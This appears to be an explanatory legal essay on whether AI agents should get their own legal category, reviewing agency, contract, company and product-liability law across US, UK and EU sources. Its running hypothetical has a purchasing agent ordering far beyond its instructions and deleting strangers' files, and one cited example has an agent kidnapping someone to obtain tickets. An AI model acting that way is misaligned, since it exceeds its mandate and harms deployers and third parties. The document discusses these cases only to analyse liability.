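# Should AI agents have their own legal category? Lessons from earlier special-purpose rights and legal forms

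## What would a separate legal status for AI agents be?

A separate legal status for AI agents would be a set of powers and duties that the law assigns to autonomous software, or to a company that it runs. The law currently treats such software as property. With its own status, an agent might own money, make contracts or be sued in its own name. Legal scholars have written about the idea since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an article on legal personhood for artificial intelligences, and legislators have now taken it up.

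A legislature can create a new kind of company managed by an AI agent, deny AI legal personhood, or do nothing and leave the courts to apply existing rules on agency, defective products and companies. Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, has a draft bill for the first option, but no legislator had introduced it as of November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law to confirm that an AI cannot be a person and that nobody can use one as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

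The disagreement is mostly about who ends up paying for harm. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal identity gives victims a defined party to claim against. (Both have a stake in the plan. John Nay runs the company leading the work on it, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.) The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, takes no side. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) lists filling gaps in liability as a reason for legal personality, and the danger of "liability shields" for developers as a reason against it. A single statute could have either effect, depending on who has to put money behind the agent and how much.

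### AI agents and legal persons

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world, for instance by buying things or by writing and running code, without a person approving each step. In the Law Commission's example, a person tells an agent to plan and book a holiday, and the agent breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination within the budget, books flights and a hotel through a web browser, and prepares an itinerary. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) similarly defines an agent as software that works toward "specific, predetermined" goals without routine human supervision. A spam filter is not an agent in this sense because it does one narrow task. One system that does qualify is Luna, which decides on stock and prices at a small shop in San Francisco and, as Quinn reports, also hires the staff.

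An AI agent usually has a developer, the business that builds the model or the agent, and a deployer, the business that uses it for its own purposes. Sometimes one company is both, but often the deployer is a much smaller company that pays for access to the developer's model.

Anyone who wants to give an AI agent rights and duties has to decide first which bundle of software will hold them, and whether it is still the same agent after an update. This can be hard because a "single" agent is often a group of running copies based on several models, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*, whereas a human being or a ship is one thing with clear boundaries.

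A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The two main groups are natural persons, who are human beings, and artificial (or juristic) persons, which include companies and states. Everything else is an object, and when an object causes harm, any legal responsibility falls on a person, such as the maker of the car or the owner of the dog. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, starts from the same premise for English law, under which people and businesses can be legally responsible for harm but an AI system cannot.

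In *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki describes legal personality as a matter of degree. A New York judge held in 2015, in a case about chimpanzees, that the law has no "in-between" position, which Kurki considers too simple in *Legal Personhood* (2023). Historical examples support Kurki's view. Roman slaves could hold property with their master's permission. In the American South before the Civil War, the law treated slaves as property for most purposes, yet prosecutors could put them on trial and they could appeal their convictions. An English wife in the eighteenth century lost her moveable goods to her husband outright, but he needed her consent to sell her land. Even today, an infant holds rights without being answerable for anything.

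Personhood is better understood as a bundle of capacities that a legislature can grant separately. For AI agents, five matter most: owning property, making contracts, suing, being sued, and being punished. Some of these are of little use alone. In an earlier chapter on AI, Kurki notes that tort liability for an AI (liability for wrongs such as negligence) would also require that the AI could own property. A court could order an agent that owns nothing to pay damages or a fine, but nobody could collect the money. And if an agent could buy and sell but could not be sued, its trading partners could never enforce a contract against it.

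### Commercial status and moral rights

The word "person" can be confusing because the law also applies it to companies, which nobody thinks can feel pain. Legislatures made companies legal persons because it was useful for a business to own assets and owe debts separately from its shareholders. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls this the instrumental ground for legal personality and contrasts it with the inherent ground, on which human beings are persons because they are human. Alexander and colleagues make much the same distinction when they say that the law *constitutes* a company as a person but only *recognises* a human being as one.

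A legal status created to assign liability is instrumental. Whether a supplier should be able to sue an AI agent for an unpaid bill doesn't depend on whether the agent is conscious or can be wronged. The central argument of *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) is that societies can create a "target" for sanctions without first settling what goes on inside the machine. Liability also doesn't require personhood. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, separates the two questions because a legislature can make a human or a company pay for what an AI system does without changing the system's legal status.

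Some critics doubt that the separation would last. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) discuss human-like and company-like personhood for AI separately, reject both, and warn of a slippery slope. The worry has some basis in American history. Kurki notes that companies in the United States now have some constitutional rights, which is more than a device for holding assets requires. But Kurki also calls that doctrine idiosyncratic, and a statute can list the capacities it grants and withhold the rest. The risk is a reason to draft carefully, and perhaps to keep the word "person" out of the statute, but it does not show that every commercial status leads to political rights.

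### A ladder of options

The possible answers form a ladder, from no change at the bottom to full personhood at the top.

| Option | What the law adds | Who holds the assets and owes the debts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary property | Nothing | The people and companies that existing rules pick out |
| Registered identifier | An official record tying the agent to a responsible person | The same people and companies |
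| Entity run by an agent | A company with software as its manager | The company, and its owner only in exceptional cases |
| Partial legal status | Chosen capacities for the agent itself | The agent within those capacities, people or companies beyond them |
| Full personhood | A general capacity to hold rights and duties | The agent |

A registered identifier works like a car's number plate. It helps a victim find somebody to sue but does not settle whether the person sued must pay. Arbel and colleagues call this task "thin" identification, meaning that every action of an AI can be traced to a human principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a register that excludes agents with unclear ownership, so nobody could register an agent that acts on its own behalf. If an agent loses its owner, its authority to act ends when its credential expires.

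When an AI agent runs a company, the company is the legal person and the agent is only its manager. Delaware's draft takes this approach. The company would have a single owner, whom the draft calls its member, and who would ordinarily have limited liability, meaning the owner could lose no more than the money put in. Limited liability is the usual rule for companies, but it matters more here because creating a new company for an agent costs almost nothing. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that an owner could split one activity among many such companies with little money in each.

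Partial legal status moves the capacities from the company to the agent. For example, a legislature might let agents make binding contracts up to a fixed sum and require a deposit to back them. The Law Commission lists some of the choices that would follow, including whether a person or company must own the agent and whether owners get limited liability. Owners with limited liability would probably have to accept duties in return, as English companies do when they register, name their directors and file annual accounts.

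The boundaries between these options are somewhat unclear. Delaware's draft gives software no general personhood, but it defines "person" to include an AI agent wherever the word refers to the company's manager. Full personhood is also ambiguous, since it could mean the full legal status of a company or of a human being. Even the company version goes further than the options below it, because the agent would not need an owner.

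### What "sui generis" means

Lawyers call a legal category *sui generis*, Latin for "of its own kind", when it is created for one kind of thing because existing categories did not seem to fit. The European Union created such a right for databases in 1996. A company form or partial legal status created only for AI agents would also be sui generis.

The usual reason for creating a separate legal status is that AI agents fit existing categories poorly. A firm acquires an AI agent as it acquires other software, yet the agent negotiates and places orders as an employee would. Courts can stretch employment law or product law to cover it, but a rule changed to suit software may then apply to human employees or to ordinary products such as toasters. Alexander and colleagues fear that such convoluted rulings will make the law less coherent as AI systems become more capable. A new category also lets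 the legislature choose a narrow set of legal capacities without importing everything that comes with an existing category. Another motive is that jurisdictions compete for business. Spotlight Delaware notes that Delaware's proposal comes as the state tries to remain the leading legal home for companies.

However, every new legal category needs a definition, and people will argue about what it covers. If the test is whether software works "without routine human supervision", a firm might change whether its agent qualifies by paying someone to click "approve" once an hour.

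### The case of the purchasing agent

A hypothetical case helps compare the options. A small firm with $500,000 in assets deploys a purchasing agent built on a large developer's model. The agent orders $400,000 of goods beyond its instructions. It also deletes files at a data-hosting service, destroying consumers' private photographs and businesses' records. The deletion causes a total loss of $3 million.

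The seller wants its $400,000. Whether the firm is bound by an order it never wanted depends on attribution, the legal step by which an act counts as the act of a particular person, and perhaps on what the seller knew about the agent's instructions.

The people who lost photographs and the businesses that lost records have a different problem, which is finding someone who owes them compensation. The candidates are the firm, the developer and possibly the hosting service. Must they prove that one of these was careless, or does strict liability apply, which requires no such proof? Does the law treat a family's photographs and a company's accounts alike, and how does it value a lost photograph?

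The firm's assets would cover only a sixth of the $3 million, even if the seller got nothing. For most of this loss, the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court may award. The developer may well be able to pay, but it did not choose the task. Would a separate status for the agent add money to pay damages, or only add another defendant that can't pay? And if the firm had put the agent in a separate company with $50,000 in the bank, could the victims reach the firm's other $450,000?

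### How to read an official evaluation

Legislatures have created special legal categories for new things before, and governments or other public bodies have sometimes reviewed whether these laws achieved their purposes. Such a review, called an official evaluation, can measure take-up, which is how many of those who could use a right or legal form do so. It can also estimate the law's effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the law, and add up the costs to the state and to everyone who has to deal with the new rules.

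Take-up is the easiest measure to count, but also the easiest to misread. Suppose 1,000 firms adopt a new company form for AI agents, and 950 of them would otherwise have run the same software inside an ordinary company. The register would list 1,000 users, but the law would have led to at most 50 new ventures.

Low take-up can also be misleading. A form may suit only a few firms but serve them well at little public expense. A right may deter rivals from copying, so that no case reaches court. Or the law may be new, and lawyers may be slow to recommend using it before a judge has interpreted it. Low take-up does count against a law whose sponsors promised wide use. It suggests that the gap they described was smaller than they thought or that the new form was badly designed. To find out which, an evaluator has to ask the people who chose not to use the law.

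Estimating an effect is harder because it requires a comparison with similar firms without the new form, a neighbouring state, or at least the years before the law. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the new companies would exist only within a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months. The committee in charge may publish interim figures on applicants and test results, and must publish a final report within six months of the end of the last trial. The reporting rules do not require any comparison with ordinary companies that use the same software. The committee would also choose the participants and could exempt them from other state rules, so a good result might come from the selection or the exemptions rather than the new form of company. Outsiders would struggle to check, since the draft exempts many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law.

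## How do agency and company law treat what an AI agent does?

The seller in the purchasing-agent case can collect its $400,000 only if it shows that the order was the firm's own. If a human employee had placed the order, a court would apply agency law, the rules on when one person (the agent) can change the legal position of another (the principal). An AI agent is generally not an agent in this legal sense, but its actions can still bind the firm that uses it, on a different legal basis.

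### How a human agent binds a principal

Suppose the firm employs a human buyer and tells her to spend no more than $20,000 on any one order. She has actual authority to do whatever she reasonably believes the firm wants, based on what it has told or shown her. A $15,000 order therefore binds the firm, but a $400,000 order falls outside her actual authority because she knows the limit.

The seller doesn't know about the limit and may be able to rely on apparent authority. The seller must reasonably believe that the purchase was authorized, and that belief must be based on something the firm did. If the firm made her its purchasing manager and had always paid for her large orders, it is still bound, even if a private memo set a limit. But she can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

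A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the firm learns what the buyer ordered and keeps the goods, the law treats the order as authorised from the start. The firm must know the important facts when it ratifies, and it must accept the whole deal, not just the profitable part.

A seller who fails on all these grounds still has a claim against the human agent who made the purchase, because anyone who acts as an agent implicitly promises that she has authority and owes damages if she doesn't. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, point out that it is hard to see how software could make such a promise, or how anyone could enforce it against a program.

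This is partly why the common law requires an agent to be a person. Seng and Tan quote the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, under which an agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties. That rules out "an inanimate object or a nonhuman animal". An agent agrees to serve, owes loyalty and can be sued for breaching that duty. The test for actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is unclear what reasonable belief would mean for software.

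The requirement is not very demanding for humans. A child can be an agent, even for a contract she could not make on her own behalf. The legal theorists Samir Chopra and Laurence White use this rule to argue that software could have authority to bind its operator without being a legal person. Seng and Tan reply that a child must still understand enough to consent to the job. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, a child who shops online with a parent's permission can bind the parent, but the computer she uses is not the parent's agent.

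### Software as a tool

A firm can still be bound by what its software does, even though the software can't be an agent. Seng and Tan give the example of a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch beer from the local store, with payment to follow. The owner has to pay because the purchase is the owner's own act, carried out through the dog, and this is true without treating the dog as an agent. Courts reached similar results for vending machines and automatic ticket barriers long before anyone used AI to buy things.

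American legislatures wrote this idea into the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted. The act uses the confusing term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without review by an individual. Two such programs can make a contract even if no human knew of the deal or read its terms. In their official comments, the drafters describe the electronic agent as a tool and reason that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own".

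The drafters also foresaw programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared. Seng and Tan thought in 2021 that none had, since all existing software acted within limits set by humans. That argument is weaker for today's agents, because no programmer decides which supplier a language model will choose or how much it will spend. But the legal result doesn't depend on it. An owner who sends a dog to buy beer must pay for the beer, even though the dog has a will of its own. The better justification for binding the owner is that the owner chose to use the dog to make the purchase.

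The main international text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The official guide published with the Model Law describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality" (UNCITRAL, 2025).

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what a system does, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, as well as at the type of contract and trade practices. The user need not know what the system was doing at each step, and an unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution. Article 7 only identifies the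 person to whom the output is attributed. Other law governs that person's liability and any claim the user has against the system's supplier.

Under Article 8, the seller cannot rely on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. For example, if an office orders 40 chairs from the same shop every year and then its software orders 40,000, the office could probably disown that order, but not one for 45 chairs.

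Article 8 is optional because some of its drafters thought that the ordinary law of mistake was sufficient and that a special rule might interfere with it. The drafters also considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when software does the contracting, but dropped it and left the problem to judges. Businesses can settle much of this by contract, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

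### What courts have decided

Few cases have tested these rules on AI. The best known began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel.

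In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on.

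The decision is weak authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada neither offered evidence about how the chatbot worked nor produced the contract terms it relied on. The airline's argument would have been odd even if the chatbot had been a human employee, since principals are routinely liable for what their agents tell customers. Rivers also based liability on the airline's failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

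*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, involved more money and a harder problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when the exchange had too few orders for the software to calculate a price. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which lost its connection to outside markets. This left the exchange with few orders. Its system then flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

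The majority held that all the contracts were valid, although no human knew about them when the programs made them. Quoine argued that they were void for mistake, a doctrine under which a contract can fail if one side is wrong about a term and the other side knows it. Because both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, the majority considered what the programmer knew and intended from the writing of the code until the trade. It asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and in order to profit from the mistake. The trial judge had found that he had not. In any case, the majority thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

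Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Any such trader would have seen an error at once. Boonen saw one, and emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown.

The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents. Nobody writes a fallback price into a language model, so there may be no programmer whose intentions explain the order. The trial judge expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count in such a case. The developer's engineers have probably never heard of the firm, and the firm's staff may have written only a few lines of instructions. Mance's test avoids this problem because it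 does not depend on what anybody actually knew, and Article 8 allows a similar inquiry into what the seller should have known. This approach gives traders less certainty, because they could later lose a bargain if a judge found the price absurd.

The first American appeal ruling on an AI agent came in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that forbids "access" to a computer without authorisation. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. JOLT Digest explains that the judge considered Amazon's refusal decisive even though the users had consented.

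The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. In the central passage, quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges call the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since a tool can't access anything in the statute's sense, the user was the one who accessed Amazon. The judges were also reluctant to expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using an assistant.

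The ruling supports the tool approach but settles little outside computer-crime law. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. They also noted Amazon could still restrict its users through its terms of service. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026).

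It also mattered that the assistant reached Amazon through the users' own computers. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that the opinion gives courts a reason to examine what the software company does to help its users. If the company does enough, courts could treat the company itself as the legally relevant actor. That could affect many agents that run entirely on a developer's servers.

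### Does the firm have to pay for the goods?

In the purchasing-agent case, the order probably binds the firm. Under American electronic-contracting law, it doesn't matter that no employee saw the order. The firm deployed the agent, set its task and expected to benefit, so a court would most likely treat the order as the firm's own act. Instructions the seller never saw are no defence, just as a private memo would not defeat a human buyer's apparent authority. UNCITRAL's model law also attributes the order to the firm as a starting point.

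The firm's best chance of escaping the contract is to show what the seller knew. If the firm had never ordered more than $5,000 of goods and the agent suddenly ordered eighty times as much, a seller who shipped without asking would be in a weak position. Under Article 8, however, the firm would also need to show that it could not reasonably have expected such an order. The seller could answer that AI agents are known to make mistakes, and that a firm which lets one spend without a cap should expect to overspend. Much depends on how specifically a court defines what the firm had to foresee, because some overspending was foreseeable but perhaps not $400,000 of it. The outcome is even less certain if the seller also used an AI agent, because then it may be that no person on either side knew about the order when it was placed.

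How much the firm owes also depends on what it does after discovering the order. If it uses or resells the goods, it has probably accepted them. If it rejects the order at once, it may owe much less than $400,000 even if the contract is valid. Under American sales law, a seller can usually demand the full price only if the buyer has accepted the goods or the seller can't reasonably resell them. If another customer would pay $360,000, the seller's loss is $40,000 plus expenses.

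If the agent has already paid, the positions are reversed, and the firm has to sue to recover its money. It can't sue the agent. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) sees this as the real problem with digital wallets for AI agents, which let the agents move money without making them legally responsible for what they do.

Winning in court also does not guarantee payment. Suppose the firm owes the seller the full $400,000 and is liable for the whole $3 million data loss. If all creditors rank equally, its $500,000 in assets would pay about 15 cents on the dollar, and the seller would receive roughly $59,000.

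### Attribution without legal status

*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a white paper in which the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, generalise from results like these. Gervais and Nay separate three matters that debates about AI personhood tend to mix. Status is whether something is a legal person. Attribution is how the law assigns intent and responsibility. Governance is the practical machinery, such as liability rules and insurance. They argue that attribution "can operate without status", because courts cannot observe intent directly and already infer it from conduct, and they impute it even to companies, which have no minds. Courts could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and assign it to the people or companies behind the system.

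Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do so. A court would consider how far the system went beyond what a human directed and how persistently it pursued its goal despite obstacles. It would also consider whether the designers meant people to trust the system, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. They call personhood "a blunt instrument" and argue that existing doctrines already serve the same purpose.

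Nay also backs Delaware's proposed company form for AI agents. The two positions are compatible, since the agent would only manage the company. But if attribution already works well, the new entity needs another justification, such as limiting the owner's risk or making agents easier to identify.

The main objection is that attribution gets weaker as an agent departs further from its instructions. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* defends a tool-based version of agency law, in which users are responsible for what their AI does, including crimes it commits on their behalf. But it makes an exception where the model "wildly violates" the scope of its job, as defined by the user's prompts, the developer's hidden instructions and the user agreement. In its example, an agent asked to book a flight kidnaps the son of an airline's chief executive and demands tickets as ransom.

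Human agency law has a similar limit. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, but usually not for those committed on a purely personal errand. The victim can still sue the employee. With an AI agent, the exception would release the user, and the victim would have nobody to hold liable unless the developer or somebody else was at fault.

The five factors don't solve this problem, because they mostly describe the system, while the court has to choose between the developer, the deployer and the user. An agent that ignores its instructions and works around every obstacle would score highly on initiative and persistence. That supports treating its conduct as intentional, but the same facts make it harder to say whose intention it was.

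The gap is more serious for some types of claim than for others. In contract, the tool rule can hold however far the agent strays, because the seller relied on an order sent by the firm's own system, and the exception for unexpected actions depends on what the seller should have realised. Wrongs that require intent or carelessness are more difficult. In California, a 2025 law known as AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lee and colleagues stress that the law doesn't create strict liability and that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. A firm can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

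A legislature could fill this gap without creating a new legal status, by making deployers answer for whatever their agents do, foreseeable or not.

### Can software run a company that nobody owns?

Company law offers another route, because a company is already a legal person. If the law counts a program's outputs as the company's decisions, the program can in practice own property and make contracts through the company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in articles from 2014 and 2015 that American law already allows this without any human owner. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can largely design its structure in a contract called the operating agreement.

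A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a certain program determines. She transfers the program and some money to the company, then resigns as a member. The company still exists without any members, and it owns the software that directs it. The program doesn't have to be a legal person, because it is neither a member nor a manager and the company is following its own operating agreement.

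The last step is the most doubtful. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, because the act lists the rules that founders can't change and this isn't one of them. He also suggests a variation in which two LLCs own each other, so neither ever lacks a member.

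Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI regulation, disputed Bayern's reading in 2018. The 90-day rule looks more like a grace period for heirs to step in when a sole owner dies than permission to operate without owners permanently. The uniform act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, which is hard to apply to a company with no members. A judge choosing between the two readings of the statute might well reject the one that left nobody in charge. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

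Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in 2018 that software could control a company and thought the result dangerous. He argued that such companies would have their greatest advantage in crime, because threats of prison do not deter software. He also doubted that any one state could stop them, since states compete for registration fees and a founder can choose the most permissive one. A founder doesn't need to take Bayern's last step and leave the company without members. If one passive member stayed and never interfered, the software would have nearly as much control, and a court would have no reason to dissolve the company for lack of members.

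Existing checks mostly work by holding a human responsible. An English company must have at least one human director, and every director of a Delaware corporation must be human. English directors must also exercise independent judgment and reasonable care. They can delegate work but must supervise it, so a director who lets an AI agent run the business unattended risks personal liability. However, the director is normally liable to the company, not directly to the people harmed. American LLCs don't need human directors, and Delaware lets an operating agreement remove almost all of a manager's duties.

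Veil piercing allows a court to ignore the separation between a company and its owners and make the owners pay the company's debts. American courts generally require that the owners treated the company as an extension of themselves, for instance by mixing its money with their own, and that respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. Underfunding the company counts in favour of piercing but is rarely enough alone. English law is much narrower. Since a 2013 UK Supreme Court decision, a court will pierce the veil only when someone uses a company to evade an obligation they already have.

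Suppose the firm in the purchasing-agent case had put its agent in a separate company with $50,000. A seller who dealt with that company could not normally reach the firm's other $450,000. The seller could have checked the company's finances or asked the firm for a guarantee, and courts tend to have little sympathy for a business that did neither. The families who lost photographs could not have protected themselves this way, so in principle they have a stronger case for piercing the corporate veil and reaching the owner's assets. The evidence on whether American courts follow this principle is mixed. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 cases found that courts pierced the veil more often in contract cases than in tort cases. Peter Oh's 2010 study of 2,908 cases found the reverse. Both studies counted only cases that reached a reported decision, so neither shows how a typical claim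 would fare.

Limited liability also does not protect people from the consequences of their own wrongs. If the firm's managers gave the agent permission to delete files that it had no need to touch, the victims could sue the firm for its own carelessness without piercing the corporate veil. Creditors can ask a court to reverse transfers that the firm made to keep money out of their reach.

Veil piercing is of little use against a company like Bayern's, because the company has no owner to hold liable. Seng and Tan distinguish companies from software because companies have people behind them, but Bayern's method removes those people. The founder could still be liable for setting the company up carelessly. But the founder may die or go bankrupt while the company goes on trading, and then victims can collect only what the company still owns.

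## Who pays under product liability and negligence when an AI agent does harm?

The families and businesses whose files the purchasing agent deleted had no contract with the firm that deployed it, so the rules on who placed an order don't help them. They have to rely on tort law, which lets people recover losses from someone they may never have dealt with. They would have to show either that a person or company was careless, for a negligence claim, or that the product was defective, for a product liability claim.

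### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence must normally prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached it, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. A firm might do this by giving an AI purchasing agent permission to delete files, and a developer might do it by releasing a model with little testing.

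Negligence law requires people to guard only against dangers that a reasonable person would have foreseen, so an agent's autonomy makes it harder for victims to win compensation. An agent picks its own route to a goal, and the firm may have foreseen the purchases but not that the agent would delete files. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank briefing, adds that when an agent misreads an instruction, it is unclear whether the user should have written a better one or the developer should have built an agent that copes with vague ones. Courts make foreseeability easier to prove by asking only whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm. A developer that knows its agents sometimes exceed their permissions can foresee that someone might lose files, even if it can't tell who.

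The victim also has to show that more care would have prevented the loss, and the defendant usually holds the logs. If an approval step would have stopped 40% of such deletions, the victim loses under the usual "more likely than not" standard of proof, because the deletion would probably have happened anyway. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this to medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Some courts compensate such patients for the lost chance of recovery, and they could do the same for people harmed by AI agents.

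When an agent deletes something it shouldn't, different companies may have trained the model, adapted it and built the tools it uses, while the firm that deployed it wrote the instructions. Each can blame the others. Interface notes that deployers often end up with the liability because they have less bargaining power than their suppliers. It proposes moving responsibility from users to developers as agents become more autonomous, an idea it takes from British law on automated vehicles. Courts would then have to decide how autonomous an agent was when it did the harm, and a deployer may be able to change an agent's autonomy with one setting.

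Herbosch thinks many scholars exaggerate how much AI disrupts tort law, since AI largely resembles ordinary products and the law needs only targeted changes. The comparison with medicine is persuasive on causation. But Herbosch confines the argument to "weak" AI that performs specific tasks, and general-purpose agents fit that description less well.

### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from defective designs and inadequate warnings. For a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is close to proving negligence, and it is expensive to do for a language model. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training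 data as a manufacturing defect, so that claimants would not have to show an alternative design. That classification fits when a developer used corrupted data by accident, but fits poorly when the developer used exactly the data it meant to use.

It can also be hard to say when an agent's mistake amounts to a defect. People who place orders make mistakes too, and an agent that errs once in 10,000 orders may be safer than the person it replaced. A court could still find the agent defective if its rare mistakes include deleting strangers' files.

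### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law partly with AI in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the developer's servers, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. It also doesn't count information as a product, so it might not cover harm an agent does by giving bad advice.

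A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. Under the preamble, which guides judges but doesn't bind them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that results. This makes it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted what a particular agent would do. Manufacturers also can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from software they still control, which usually includes an agent that they host and update.

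Claimants get considerable help with proof. Once they have made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

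The directive also reduces the problem of many contributors. The maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component can each be liable for the whole loss, and they settle their shares between themselves. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer. A contract cannot take these rights away from the victim.

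Two defences matter for AI agents. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may exclude liability for harm done during a developer's own tests. Unless national law removes the second defence, a manufacturer is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant to this defence.

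The directive is much narrower on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If a defective device burns a freelancer's laptop, which she uses for both work and leisure, she can claim for the laptop but not for her client files.

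Product liability excludes purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are therefore liable without proof of fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer.

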